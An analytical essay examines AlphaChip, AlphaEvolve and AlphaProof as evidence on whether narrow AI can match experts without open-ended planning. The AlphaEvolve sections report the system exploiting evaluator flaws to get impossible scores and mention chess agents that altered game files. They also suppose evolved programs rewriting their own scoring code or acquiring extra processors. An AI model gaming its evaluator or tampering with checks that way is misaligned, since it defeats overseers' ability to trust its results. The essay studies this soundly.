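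*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts 10 AlphaChip layouts in Google's TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and seven in Google's Axion processors. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing where they came from, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied, and it produced the best layout more often than human experts did. This is the best evidence in AlphaChip's favor, because the engineers judged final quality, not the proxy. But outsiders cannot check it, since the blocks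 are confidential and the software licenses forbid published comparisons.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google released code for the method in January 2022. In February 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, an attempt to reproduce the results on public chip designs. They trained the system from scratch on each design and found that annealing and human experts did better. Kahng had led the development of RePlAce.

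In June 2023 the chip-design researcher Igor Markov went further in *The False Dawn*. He combined this study with an unpublished one from inside Google and concluded that Google's method lags behind human designers, annealing and commercial software. He also objected that the *Nature* paper withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. Goldie and colleagues reply that Markov collected no new data and did not disclose that he had co-authored the unpublished study. A Google committee had declined to publish that study because it judged that the experiments did not support the conclusions.

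In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper announcing an investigation. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal concluded in April 2024 that "little" needed correcting. In September 2024, it removed the note and published an addendum describing the method in more detail, and Google released AlphaChip's pre-trained weights. The journal's decision supports the paper's integrity, but it does not show how AlphaChip would compare with good annealing on other chips.

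Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean published their reply that November, after Markov's critique had appeared in a computing magazine. Their main complaint was that the San Diego study had not pre-trained the network, which they compared to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. On Ariane, an open-source processor, they reported that a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one achieved in six. They also objected that the study used too little computing power, stopped training runs too early, and relied on older manufacturing processes, in which wiring problems arise differently.

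Cheng, Kahng and colleagues then repeated the comparison with these objections in mind. An engineering journal accepted their paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

| | Google's *Nature* paper | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released weights, from 20 TPU blocks |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
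| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training rounds | Until progress stopped | 200 | Up to 400 |
| Manufacturing process | 7 nanometers or smaller | 45 and 12 | 45, 12 and 7 |

Cheng and colleagues defend using half as much hardware as Google on the grounds that Google's own engineers recommended a setup with eight processors, and that extra collectors speed up training without improving the results. Their runs on Google's version of Ariane also scored slightly better than Google's published reference result, which suggests that they were using AlphaChip correctly.

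They gave annealing an improvement from 1994, in which 80 parallel searches periodically stop and the weakest continue from copies of the best. The test covered three public designs in three manufacturing processes. Annealing got a better proxy score than AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter finished wires in seven, though AlphaChip had the better total slack in a majority. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five cases out of six. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in the 45-nanometer process were as follows:

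| | AlphaChip | Annealing | Commercial tool | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Finished wire length (meters) | 33.2 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
| Power (watts) | 4.57 | 4.51 | 4.43 | 4.47 |
| Area (square millimeters) | 1.944 | 1.939 | 1.916 | 1.920 |
| Total lateness (nanoseconds) | 1,487 | 3,013 | 356 | 322 |
| Computing (processor-hours) | 21,507 | 896 | 2.6 | None listed |

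As with the toy design, the proxy cost was a poor guide to the quality of this one. The human layout had the worst proxy cost of the four, yet it beat AlphaChip's on every measure of the finished block. The annealing layout had the best proxy cost and by far the worst timing, so optimizing this reward better would not necessarily produce better chips.

To find out how common this is, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with good proxy scores and compared their ranking by proxy score with their rankings on the finished chip's measurements. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, and one of about 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length and 0.32 for power, but less than 0.1 for area and both measures of timing. This shows that the proxy is a poor guide for choosing among good layouts. Goldie and colleagues had said of a similar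 test in 2023 that a weak positive correlation is still positive. The test also can't show whether the proxy separates good layouts from terrible ones, since all 30 had good scores.

Pre-training helped less than Google had reported. On Ariane, a pre-trained network took about as long to reach a good layout as an untrained one. On a version four times as large, with 532 macros, training from scratch failed. The pre-trained network succeeded after 189 hours, but annealing found a better layout in 10 hours. Google says it has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros.

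Neither side has tested AlphaChip on the designs the other used. Google's best results come from TPU blocks that outsiders can't examine, while the San Diego group used public designs that may not resemble them. AlphaChip could be very good at successive generations of one company's chips, which it trained on, and mediocre elsewhere. Google's continued use of its layouts is evidence that they are good enough for expensive products, but it doesn't show that modern annealing would have done worse. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results. Google could settle much of this by releasing a few old TPU blocks along with the engineers' layouts.

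Three papers from 2026 try to improve the reward or the method. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* argues that layout quality depends on many things besides wire length, including power delivery and electrical behavior, and favors learning the reward from experts' layouts. The other two use general AI models. In *See it to Place it*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash guides a specialist placement program toward better solutions. *MAGE* uses a team of general AI agents that inspect pictures of a layout and suggest changes. One agent proposed moving the lower macros up by 10 micrometers, which would fix 158 violations of a spacing rule.

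### What engineers still did

Before AlphaChip placed its first macro, Google's engineers decided what the chip should do, designed its architecture and wrote the code that describes its circuits. Commercial software turned that code into a netlist, using a block size and connection points that the engineers had chosen. Another program grouped the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters. The engineers also wrote the reward function, set its weights and fixed the order in which AlphaChip places the macros.

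After AlphaChip finished, a commercial tool placed the standard cells. For the TPU described in the *Nature* paper, an outside company then did the detailed wiring, distributed the clock signal and made the final timing corrections. Checking that the circuits computed correctly was also a separate job.

Human designers who cannot find a good layout can also ask the people who wrote the circuit code to change it to make placement easier. AlphaChip can only place the macros from the netlist it receives. Finding out which constraints are negotiable and persuading a colleague to relax one is much closer to open-ended planning than choosing a grid cell is.

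### AlphaChip as a counterexample

AlphaChip did no open-ended plan search. Its layouts went into processors that train and run Google's AI models, so in a sense it helped to produce more computing power. But its inputs described only components and wires, and its reward depended only on the proxy, so it could not represent this effect or aim for it. If it exploited the reward, it would produce a bad layout, which the commercial software would probably expose at the next step.

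The problem's difficulty by an independent standard is harder to judge. Floorplanning is NP-hard, like the simplified models of protein folding, and it took experts months per chip. Yet the commercial tool laid out BlackParrot in about 20 minutes, using less wire, power and area than the human expert's version. The months of human work are therefore not a reliable measure of difficulty, although TPU blocks may be much harder, and commercial tools lost Google's blind test on them.

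The rules of chess define winning, but the people who prepared the floorplanning problem had to invent a score. The evidence from San Diego suggests that they only partly succeeded. A computer can check a layout properly, but the check is too slow to learn from, and the faster score used in its place sometimes rates the worse chip higher. Floorplanning is therefore formalizable in a weaker sense than chess.

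The dispute over AlphaChip hardly matters to the strict version of the claim, because AlphaChip's main software rivals, annealing and commercial placement tools, are also narrow and search only through layouts. If floorplanning counts as a hard problem, some narrow program can do it well. However, AlphaChip is much weaker evidence that narrow systems can surpass human experts than AlphaGo, which beat human champions in public matches, or AlphaFold, which won a blind contest run by outsiders. AlphaChip does little to weaken the threshold version, because its defenders can point to everything the engineers did before and after placement.

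Narrow software also came first, which counts somewhat against the practical version. AlphaChip's layouts were in Google's production designs by 2020, years before general models began to help with placement. General models are now taking on some of the earlier design work that AlphaChip left to people. In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits for its own chip, Jalapeño, and for AMD. 凤凰网 reports that the models redesigned circuits and rewrote circuit code rather than moving macros, and that OpenAI estimates a 13% reduction in the standard-cell area of one Jalapeño unit and 10% in another. But rewriting circuits does not require a general agent with free use of a computer either, since Google's AlphaEvolve has improved chip circuits by searching through programs that are scored automatically.

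## AlphaEvolve: searching for programs under an automatic score

AlphaEvolve, another system from Google DeepMind, searches for computer programs. Like AlphaChip, it uses an automatic score to choose which candidates to build on. But Google's general language model Gemini writes the candidates, and a program can do many more things than a chip layout can. Both differences make it harder to say whether AlphaEvolve is a narrow system.

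### How the loop works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the method. The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also writes the evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with other programs that scored well.
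2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, a description of the problem and any advice from the user.
3. Gemini proposes changes to the parent, giving each piece of old code and its replacement.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the database, where they can become parents.

The database keeps programs of different kinds so that the search does not settle too early on variations of one idea. Novikov and colleagues also tried asking Gemini to improve the same starting program repeatedly, without building on earlier successes. This performed clearly worse on both problems they tested.

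For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer. The program might get 1,000 seconds to improve on the best answer so far. A single request to a language model is slow, but the program the model writes can test millions of candidates.

AlphaEvolve has two main forerunners at DeepMind. AlphaTensor (2022) was a specialist system that used reinforcement learning to find faster ways of multiplying matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). FunSearch (2023) combined a language model with evolution, but it changed only one short function and needed millions of samples from the model. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists FunSearch among the first systems based on language models to get results on open problems. FunSearch found record-size cap sets (sets of points with no three in a line)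 and better rules for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of samples.

### Results in computing

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for two-by-two matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it at two levels gives 7 × 7 = 49 for four-by-four matrices. AlphaTensor had reached 47, but only in an arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1.

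Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they cannot be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, which is where most of the savings come from. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known method for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. For two three-by-three matrices, it only matched the existing record of 23 multiplications.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems:

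| Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centers | The rule Google was using | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| Dividing up matrix calculations for training Gemini | A rule designed by experts | 23% faster calculations and 1% less training time |
| Simplifying an arithmetic circuit for a TPU | An already highly optimized design | Removed some unnecessary bits |
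| Speeding up attention, a central calculation in language models | Code already optimized by a compiler | 32% faster |

The new scheduling rule fits on one line. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to a machine with a high score. If the job would take half of each resource, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take half of the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, the score is −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The rule therefore avoids leaving machines with plenty of free memory and no processors to use it. Google tested it in a simulator before deploying it, and measurements across its data centers then confirmed the gain.

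The circuit result is the weakest of the four, because software used later in the design process found the same saving independently.

In *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, Beyer (2026) announced AlphaEvolve's release to all of Google's cloud customers in July. AlphaEvolve also has open-source rivals, including one that matches or beats its published results on five of nine benchmarks, according to *CodeEvolve* (2025).

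### A trial on 67 mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, November 2025) reports the broadest test of AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The team included the Fields medalist Terence Tao. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. The table gives examples of improvements and shortfalls.

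| Problem | Best known | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Most points on a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 cubes of side 1 | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Largest object that fits through a certain corridor with two turns (volume) | About 1.77 | At least 1.81 |
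| Greatest minimum distance between 200 points on a sphere | 0.26099 | 0.26082 |
| Longest sequence of 1s and −1s in which sums of every d-th term stay between −2 and 2 | 1,160 | 380 |

The grid result is one of the more impressive ones. Other researchers had guessed that 112 points were possible but had not found an arrangement after many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after the team gave it a hint that the best arrangements were probably nearly symmetrical, with most points near the edge.

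Advice often made a large difference. In a problem about sets of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record until the team showed it code for a known construction. The sequence in the last row reached a length of 380 with a hint, but only about 200 without it. AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples to several open conjectures, but this is a failure only if the conjectures are false.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are already within reach of current mathematics, but for which nobody had taken the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight. Setting up a problem took them up to a few hours on average. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes many months of work to discover which constraints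 and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Even when a problem can be formalized, stating it well can take much longer than writing a first evaluator.

### An exploit and its repair

AlphaEvolve sometimes got high scores through flaws in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon", and one of their examples concerns triangles in graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined in pairs by lines called edges. Let ρ be the share of possible edges that a graph contains and t the share of possible triangles. The problem is to find the curve that gives the lowest possible t for every ρ. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already solved it, so the team could compare AlphaEvolve's answer with the true curve.

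They asked for 100 lists of numbers, each describing a large graph, without saying what the lists were for. The evaluator calculated ρ and t for each graph, plotted them as a point, and joined neighboring points with straight lines. The score was the area under these lines, and smaller was better. AlphaEvolve soon scored lower than the area under the true curve, which should have been impossible.

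The straight lines were the mistake, because the true curve bulges upward in places and a straight line between two points on it can pass through values of ρ and t that no graph has. For example, the lowest possible t rises from 0 at ρ = 1/2 to 2/9 at ρ = 2/3. Halfway between them, the straight line gives 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives 0.119. AlphaEvolve had placed its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

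The team fixed the evaluator using two facts. Removing edges never creates triangles, so the lowest possible t at any ρ smaller than a given graph's is no higher than that graph's t. Adding edges raises the lowest possible t by at most three times the increase in ρ. The new evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all these lines. This area cannot be smaller than the area under the true curve.

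Applied to the stretch between 1/2 and 2/3, the two methods give these areas:

| Graphs supplied | Straight lines | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|
| The best graph at each end | 0.0185 | 0.0288 |
| The same two and the best graph halfway along | 0.0192 | 0.0243 |
| Enough of the best graphs to trace the true curve | 0.0194 | 0.0194 |

Adding a correct graph in the middle makes the score worse with straight lines but better with the repaired method. After this repair, AlphaEvolve converged on the right answer.

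Keeping the programs with the best scores was enough for AlphaEvolve to find this exploit without identifying the problem it was working on. The team could recognize the exploit because they knew the true answer, but on an open problem they might have mistaken the same result for a discovery.

A surprising score can also be correct. In a problem about polynomials, the team thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers satisfied a certain inequality. They used AlphaEvolve to confirm this by ruling out all other pairs, but it failed to rule out some of them. The team then realized that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, and another mathematician later proved two inequalities that AlphaEvolve's results had suggested.

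Other exploits relied on approximate arithmetic. In the first problem the team tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one for which the method for estimating areas gave wrong results. The team later got good results on similar problems by allowing only functions made of flat steps of fixed width. For a problem about seven infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie inside a limited cube, so that AlphaEvolve could not use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that any mathematical result from such a system needs either a computer-checkable proof or an expert to certify it.

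### What an evolved program can reach

These exploits only produced false mathematical results, but the chess-playing agents that gamed their task altered files on the computer running the game. Much of the difference comes from how AlphaEvolve's programs run.

The markers in the code limit which lines Gemini may rewrite, but not what the new lines do. A program can open files, start other programs or send messages over a network if the computer running it allows this. If each program runs on an isolated machine and returns only a list of numbers for a separate program to score, the worst outcome is a bad list with a high score. If the program can instead change the scoring code while it runs, a version that gives itself a perfect score will survive, and later versions will inherit the code that does this. The language model and the mathematical problem are the same in both cases, but the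 action space is much wider in the second.

Selection could even produce an instrumental strategy. A program with a fixed time to search for better answers would usually score higher with extra processors. If the computer allowed it, a change that happened to obtain them would tend to survive, whether or not Gemini had proposed it for that reason. The loopholes that Georgiev and colleagues list are much milder than this. Google also limited the effects of the scheduling rule. The rule only ranks machines the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it.

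Gemini also has far more knowledge than AlphaZero or AlphaFold. For several classic inequalities, it proposed the known form of the answer within one or two attempts, apparently because it recognized the formula being scored. Its knowledge also covers computers, scoring programs and data centers, and it could write code that targets any of them. AlphaEvolve is therefore only as narrow as its prompts, its evaluator and the computer running its programs make it.

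Georgiev and colleagues loosened these limits in one experiment, in which AlphaEvolve had to write programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could pay to test the function at chosen points, to question a language model that had been given the function, or to ask another model for help and run any code it returned. AlphaEvolve produced programs that asked whether the function was periodic, passed the answers to the second model, and ran the search code that the model wrote. Such a program is already a simple agent. The team could afford only a very cheap model to answer the questions, and they list unreliable answers from cheap models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited.

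Two of the results at Google resemble instrumental strategies, since one freed up computing power and the other shortened the training of Gemini, the model inside AlphaEvolve. Unlike AlphaChip, Gemini could in principle have understood effects like these. But AlphaEvolve selected programs by their measured performance, and Google's engineers chose the tasks and decided to use the results.

AlphaEvolve is also a counterexample to the strict version of the claim, though a less clear one than AlphaTensor. It searched only through programs, and it found a method of Strassen's kind that uses fewer than 49 multiplications, which nobody had done in 56 years. But its language model, Gemini, learned from human writing that includes plans for acting in the world, so it is hard to say that open-ended planning played no part in its training.

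Matrix multiplication gives some support to both sides of the dispute over the practical version, because the specialist system came first and one built around a general model then surpassed it on many matrix sizes. DeepMind has since taken the general-model approach further. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that improve algorithms for quantum computers, with computer-checked proofs to verify the results.

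## AlphaProof: searching for proofs that a computer can check

AlphaEvolve found flaws in its evaluators that mathematicians had to notice and repair. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has an evaluator much harder to exploit. It searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. In July 2024 it earned most of the points in a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes the full method. In 2021, Yudkowsky, Ngo and Soares all wrote down what they expected from theorem proving, so AlphaProof also gives some indication of how useful their arguments are for making predictions.

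### A very short proof

A mathematician who uses Lean writes both the theorem and its proof as code. Asterisk's *automating math* compares checking the result to clicking a "verify" button, and points out that a program that can check proofs can't necessarily find them. AlphaProof searches for proofs that Lean can check.

People usually build a Lean proof out of tactics, small programs that each move the argument forward. After every tactic, Lean displays the proof state, which lists the known facts and the goals that remain. Take the statement that, for any P and Q, if "P and Q" is true then "Q and P" is true. Lean writes "and" as ∧, and four tactics are enough:

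| Tactic | Effect | Goals left |
|---|---|---|
| `intro P Q h` | Assumes P ∧ Q and calls this fact h | Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | Splits the goal in two | Q, and separately P |
| `exact h.2` | Proves Q from the second half of h | P |
| `exact h.1` | Proves P from the first half of h | None |

Lean then turns the steps into a single object, and a trusted core program called the kernel checks it. If a bug in a tactic produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it.

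Tactics can also be far more powerful than these. Mathlib, a shared library written by Lean's users, contains thousands of proved theorems and some tactics that handle whole classes of problems. In a supplement to their paper, Hubert and colleagues print AlphaProof's solution to an Olympiad problem from 2020. Four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 add up to 1, and the task is to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) × aᵃ × bᵇ × cᶜ × dᵈ < 1

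AlphaProof needed two tactics. One uses a Mathlib theorem about averages, which implies that the product of the four powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The other gives the remaining inequality to an automatic solver, with facts about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a as hints. People had written both the theorem and the solver, and AlphaProof chose them and found hints that worked.

### Search when every part needs a proof

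Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof combines a neural network with a tree search and uses nearly the same rule to decide which branch to follow. The network, which has 3 billion weights, reads the proof state as text, suggests tactics and estimates how many more are needed to finish the proof. Lean runs each tactic and returns the new state, just as the rules of chess determine the new position after each move in AlphaZero.

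Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. During the search, a branch that needs k more tactics has a value of 0.99^(k−1). A tactic that finishes the goal is therefore worth 1, one that begins a 10-step proof is worth 0.91, and one that begins a 50-step proof is worth 0.61.

AlphaProof cannot consider every possible tactic, because a tactic can be almost any string of text, whereas chess moves fit on a fixed list. Instead, the network suggests six tactics for each new state. Lean discards those that fail, and the search merges those that lead to the same state. The network suggests more tactics for states that the search keeps revisiting. With the published settings, it generates the first extra batch after roughly 2,150 visits to a state.

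Proofs also differ from games because some steps create several goals. A chess player needs only one good move, but after `constructor` in the example above, both P and Q need proofs. At such points AlphaProof concentrates on the subgoal it estimates to be hardest, and it rates the whole state by that subgoal alone. The four-tactic proof therefore scores −3, the length of its longest branch, rather than −4. Hubert and colleagues note that this scoring rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

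AlphaProof has no opponent and can return to any earlier state, so it never has to commit to a step. Instead, it grows one search tree until it finds a complete proof or disproof, or uses up its computing budget.

### Eighty million statements

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. It then trained by reinforcement learning, which needs a large supply of problems. AlphaZero produces its own problems by playing games, but no single starting position leads to every theorem, and people had translated relatively few problems into Lean.

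DeepMind's team trained a version of Gemini to translate problems into Lean, starting from about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. It turned roughly 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. The translations were often wrong. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, a single attempt succeeded 60% of the time, and only 33% of the time in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

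Wrong translations do little damage in training, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove them. It attempts disproofs about as often as proofs, and the network learns only from those that Lean has accepted. A scheduling program favors new problems and those that AlphaProof solves on some attempts but not others. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days.

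A wrong translation matters much more to someone who wants to rely on the result. Lean can guarantee that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so a prover gets full reward for a worthless proof. Hubert and colleagues found such statements in a standard benchmark and corrected them.

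The training software also creates a possible loophole, because it temporarily marks other subgoals as proved so that AlphaProof can work on one at a time. A separate run of ordinary Lean therefore checks every finished proof and confirms that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Specification gaming is still possible in principle, but mostly through errors in the problem, because this check is so strict.

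### Practicing on variants

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem itself and on variants of it. Gemini writes the variants, such as special cases, generalizations, analogies and lemmas that might help. It uses promising variants as examples for new ones, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on them all by reinforcement learning, and stops if it proves the original problem.

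Hubert and colleagues connect the method to George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, which advises mathematicians to try a related, often simpler problem first. A person who follows this advice is making a plan, whereas AlphaProof practices on related problems because its engineers built that step into a procedure that runs the same way for every hard problem.

The team tested AlphaProof on 258 past Olympiad problems and 189 from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates:

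| Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even the two-minute search did far better on the Putnam problems than the best earlier system in the comparison, which solved 5.3%. On the Olympiad problems, AlphaProof with its largest computing budget solved 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the two-minute search had solved 11% of the combinatorics problems, so 360,000 times as much computing did not quite double the share solved.

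The researchers removed Lean proofs of the test problems from the training data, but they could not rule out that the network had been trained on ordinary-language solutions to some old problems. Testing on a new contest avoids this difficulty.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind's team froze AlphaProof before the organizers released the problems in July 2024. Experts then translated the five problems that were not plane geometry into Lean by hand. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the contest's problem selection committee, had agreed to judge the solutions. They had advised that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems. One of the combinatorics problems was so awkward to express in Lean that the experts failed to translate it on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator also produced correct versions of the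 three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve.

| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Not solved | |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Not solved | |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

AlphaProof would have solved nothing under contest rules, because each of its solutions required training on variants of the problem, which took longer than the two sessions of four and a half hours that contestants get. But it solved problem 6, which only five contestants did, and Gowers and Myers gave full marks to all the solutions. The total was 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) quotes Gowers, who called one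 non-obvious construction "well beyond what I thought was state of the art."

The general model Gemini 1.5 Pro helped AlphaProof solve its three problems. Each required an answer, such as all numbers with some property, as well as a proof, and Lean cannot check a proof until the answer is filled in. Gemini, with access to the programming language Python, suggested 500 answers per problem, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to 10 minutes trying to disprove each suggestion. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but just 7% for problem 6.

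A different system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked some of the concepts needed to state such problems, including parts of the theory of circles inside triangles. AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that works out consequences by fixed rules. For problem 4, it added a point to the diagram to form a right angle, which produced the pairs of similar triangles that the proof needed. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53% for the original AlphaGeometry. Its problems come from a much smaller part of mathematics than AlphaProof's, so its 19-second solution to problem 4 is weak evidence of how hard the other problems were.

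### Contest problems and open problems

An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians were shocked when several AI models solved five of the six problems in the following year's contest, but that success at such puzzles did not guarantee progress in research.

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Contest problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, while research also requires developing new ones, which they call theory building. They leave open how an AI might acquire a sense of which ideas are interesting or beautiful. They also expected a project like theirs to need more computing power than most academic groups have, but *NanoProof* (2026) describes an open-source prover that closely follows AlphaProof's search.

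Theory building lacks an automatic evaluator, because Lean can confirm that a definition makes sense but not that it will be useful. A defender of the threshold version could say that open-ended planning starts here, but inventing a definition involves the outside world no more than proving a theorem does. A task like curing cancer is impossible to score automatically and also depends on the physical world. In mathematics, a problem can have the first feature and almost none of the second.

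DeepMind has since used AlphaProof on open problems, but as a tool for general models. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes the system, AlphaProof Nexus. Copies of Gemini outline proofs in Lean with some steps missing, and an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's develops the best outlines. The copies can call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps, according to *OEIS Open* (2026). The system solved 9 of the 353 problems it tried from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

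People still did some of the work around these proofs. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* says that Gergely Bérczi, the first research mathematician to use Nexus, identified suitable problems, validated the solutions and helped write them up in ordinary language. Bérczi is a co-author of the Nexus paper, so his experience is not an independent test. First Proof, a group of mathematicians, runs an independent test that is open to AI systems in general. In June 2026 it published results on ten new research problems. About thirty referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. The best of the four entrants, an agent-based system called ProofCouncil that Bérczi helped develop, solved six.

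Some other systems also still use specialized proof search. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover from the company Harmonic that combines a search much like AlphaProof's with a component that reasons in ordinary language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's prover reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems and that two other Lean agents have solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam.

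### Forecasts from 2021

In conversations in September 2021, Ngo told Yudkowsky that he expected an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without having goals about the real world. The training might involve one program setting problems for another. Yudkowsky answered that people prove theorems with the same mental machinery they use to make hand axes and deal with one another. He argued that anyone who understood that machinery would find it more plausible that skill at proofs might carry over to manipulating people.

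He nevertheless conceded that a machine might prove a hard conjecture without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. One plausible way to get the proof, he said, would be to build a "shallow mind" that had memorized a vast number of simple proof patterns through self-play. Wide memory and deep search might be enough. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

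Yudkowsky added that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. A prover would need something like AlphaZero's search around it to direct it, but this search might be powerful without reflecting on itself. He thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman formal prover that was not agentic.

AlphaProof closely resembles that design. Its network has learned many proof patterns, and an AlphaZero-style search directs how it uses them. Its subgoals are all statements in Lean, and the search contains no other kind of plan. The network may have learned some facts about computers or people from its early training on code, but no later stage rewarded it for using them. Nobody has established how deeply it understands mathematics, so we don't know whether it is a "shallow mind" in Yudkowsky's sense.

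The result therefore supports part of what Ngo expected. A system can prove hard theorems without anything that looks like a goal about the real world, at least up to the level of a very good contestant. AlphaProof doesn't test the claim about performance far beyond human level, because it left two of the five problems it attempted unsolved and needed days for the rest. It supports Yudkowsky's concession to the same extent, but it could hardly have refuted him, since he had said only that such a prover was possible.

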